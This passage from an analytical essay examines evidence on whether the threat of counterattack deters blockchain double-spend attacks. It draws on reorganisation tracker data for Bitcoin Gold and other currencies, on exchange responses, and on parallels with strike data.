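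Other strike records give mixed support for the war of attrition. *What Did Unions Do... An Analysis of Canadian Strike Data, 1901-14* found that the best model depended on the issue in dispute. Screening models, in which unions use strikes to learn about a firm's profits, did poorly when the issue was not wages, and a model with elements of a war of attrition did best for strikes over several issues. *Strikes and Wages* tested the screening explanation on a large sample of collective agreements and found no systematic relation between wages and strike outcomes. Evidence against screening doesn't establish the war of attrition, since the parties might have been bargaining in ways that neither model describes.

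### Double-spends and counterattacks

The participants in a strike are known, even if their costs are uncertain, whereas in a double-spend attack the ledger shows which addresses received the coins but not who controls those addresses.

The best record of possible fights comes from the Reorg Tracker, a monitoring system whose data Moroz and colleagues analysed. *An Empirical Analysis of Chain Reorganizations*, a student thesis, describes a system of this kind and combines its results with market data. Between July 2019 and February 2020, the tracker watched 20 currencies, chosen for their market value and because they seemed vulnerable to attackers with rented hashrate. Most reorganisations are harmless. They replace one or two blocks after different miners find a block at about the same time. The tracker also found 18 double-spends, on four currencies:

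| Currency | Dates | Double-spends | Approximate value | Victim or response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Litecoin Cash | 4–7 July 2019 | 6 | $50,000 | Apparently one victim, with no sign of a counterattack |
| Expanse | 29 July 2019 | 1 | $10 | Probably an exchange |
| Vertcoin | 1 December 2019 | 1 | $30 | Unknown |
| Bitcoin Gold | 23–24 January 2020 | 2 | $70,000 | Binance lengthened its waiting period |
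| Bitcoin Gold | 8–11 February 2020 | 8 | $120,000 | Four apparent counterattacks |

The attacks on Litecoin Cash replaced between 40 and 100 blocks each. All six took coins that had gone to one address and sent them to another, which suggests that the same attacker robbed the same victim repeatedly. The thefts of $10 and $30 would hardly have been worth the effort. Moroz and colleagues see such cases as evidence that some attacks are very cheap, but these thefts may also have been tests.

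The eight reorganisations of Bitcoin Gold in February 2020 appear to form three fights, one with four moves and two with two moves each. If the first move in each fight was an attack, the last was a counterattack, and the defender ended up with the coins all three times. Three fights are too few to show that defenders have an advantage, because even if each side were equally likely to move last, there would be a one-in-eight chance of the defender doing so in all three.

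These may not have been fights. Lovejoy described them as counterattacks, but nobody has publicly identified the parties or established what they paid for hashrate. One person testing software could have moved her own coins back and forth, or two thieves could have been fighting over coins that belonged to neither. The total of $120,000 may count the same coins more than once, so it doesn't measure how much anyone stood to lose. Records from the exchanges and hashrate rental markets could show whether different people made the opposing moves.

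If the three sequences were real fights between a thief and a victim, the basic Retaliation game can't explain them. But with so few short sequences and unknown costs, we can't tell which variant of the game would.

### Longer waits, delistings and new rules

Most known responses to attacks did not involve striking back. In May 2018, attackers stole about $17.5 million in Bitcoin Gold, the largest theft on Moroz and colleagues' list. The currency's team advised exchanges to wait for more blocks before accepting large deposits, then changed the mining puzzle so attackers couldn't use hashrate built for the old one. Bittrex, the exchange listed as the victim, stopped trading the currency later that year. The new puzzle did not prevent the attacks of 2020.

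In January 2020, the attackers replaced about 15 blocks at a time, and Binance then raised its waiting period for withdrawals from 12 blocks to 20. If the net cost of an attack is proportional to the waiting period, the change made an attack on Binance about two-thirds more expensive. It also made honest customers wait longer, but it didn't require the exchange to be ready to fight back.

Ethereum Classic lost about $1.1 million to 12 attacks in January 2019. Aronoff and Ardis note that attacks on Ethereum Classic and Bitcoin Gold continued into 2020. In August 2020, Ethereum Classic suffered three deep reorganisations, the first of which replaced more than 3,000 blocks. Coinbase lengthened its waiting period to about two weeks, and the currency's developers introduced a rule that made it harder for a late chain to replace a long stretch of the ledger. Like ADESS, the rule raised the cost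 of an attack without requiring the victim to do anything.

In September 2025, a reorganisation of Monero replaced 18 blocks while Qubic, a rival project, was directing a large amount of hashrate at the currency. The exchange Kraken had suspended Monero deposits the month before. There is no public evidence that a victim counterattacked in this case or in the Ethereum Classic attacks of 2020. A deep reorganisation also does not prove theft, since a miner may want the block rewards or the publicity.

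Hackers used a software flaw to steal $40 million in bitcoin from Binance in May 2019. According to Moroz and colleagues, Binance's chief executive considered recruiting large mining pools to rewrite the ledger, but abandoned the idea. Recovering the coins would have required the same kind of attack as a double-spend, although the original theft was not one.

### What an absence of attacks can show

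Parker and Thompson could study the flies that attacked a pair and left without a struggle, but a ledger contains no record of a thief who considered an attack and decided against it. The absence of a fight could mean that the threat of retaliation worked or that nobody was interested in attacking. The strike records have a similar gap, because they leave out wage disputes settled without a strike.

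Moroz and colleagues knew of no double-spend in which an attacker used superior hashrate against Bitcoin or Ethereum between 2015 and early 2020. Both ledgers carried payments that seemed large enough to be worth stealing. But a shortage of hashrate to rent, miners' investment in their equipment, or trust between the parties could each explain the lack of attacks, even if attackers did not expect retaliation. Some of the large payments may also have been between accounts with the same owner.

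Bitcoin Cash uses the same mining machines as Bitcoin, so a Bitcoin mining pool can switch its machines over to attack it. In February 2020, the largest Bitcoin pool had more than three times the hashrate of the whole Bitcoin Cash network. NiceHash offered only about a tenth of Bitcoin Cash's hashrate, so a victim couldn't have rented enough there to outmine the pool. The tracker nevertheless recorded no double-spend on Bitcoin Cash. Something other than the threat of a rented counterattack probably deterred the pool, such as its long-term interest in mining or the likelihood that its members would leave.

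Even a long period without attacks may be weak evidence of deterrence. The tracker's 18 double-spends fall into five episodes, one for each row of the table, over about seven and a half months. That is roughly 0.4 episodes per currency per year. If episodes occur independently at this rate, a currency has about a two-in-three chance of avoiding one for a year. Suppose its exchanges now prepare to retaliate. A year without an attack is only 1.5 times as likely if retaliation prevents every attack as it is if retaliation has no effect. With eight such currencies, the probability that all of them would avoid attacks for a year if retaliation had no effect falls below 5 percent. Two of the five episodes hit Bitcoin Gold, so the risk varies between currencies, and a real test would need more data.

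Better evidence would come from comparing two exchanges that trade the same currency and have the same waiting period. The hashrate needed to attack either one costs the same, and a fall in the coin's value affects both. If one exchange announces that it can retaliate automatically and this deters thieves, attacks on that exchange should fall and some may move to the other, whereas if thieves have lost interest in the currency, attacks on both should fall.

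The date of the announcement matters because a secret ability to strike back can't deter anyone. Researchers would need to know when each exchange installed its software and when potential attackers learned of it. They would also need records of deposit sizes, waiting periods and available hashrate, to rule out that an attack had simply become less profitable.

Exchanges are likely to prepare to retaliate just after an attack, when they may also lengthen their waiting periods or check customers more carefully. A simple comparison of attacks before and after would mix the effects of these changes with the effect of retaliation. A company that sold retaliation as a service could avoid this problem by enrolling willing exchanges in random order and announcing each one as it joined. The attack rate among exchanges still waiting would then show how often attacks occur without the threat.
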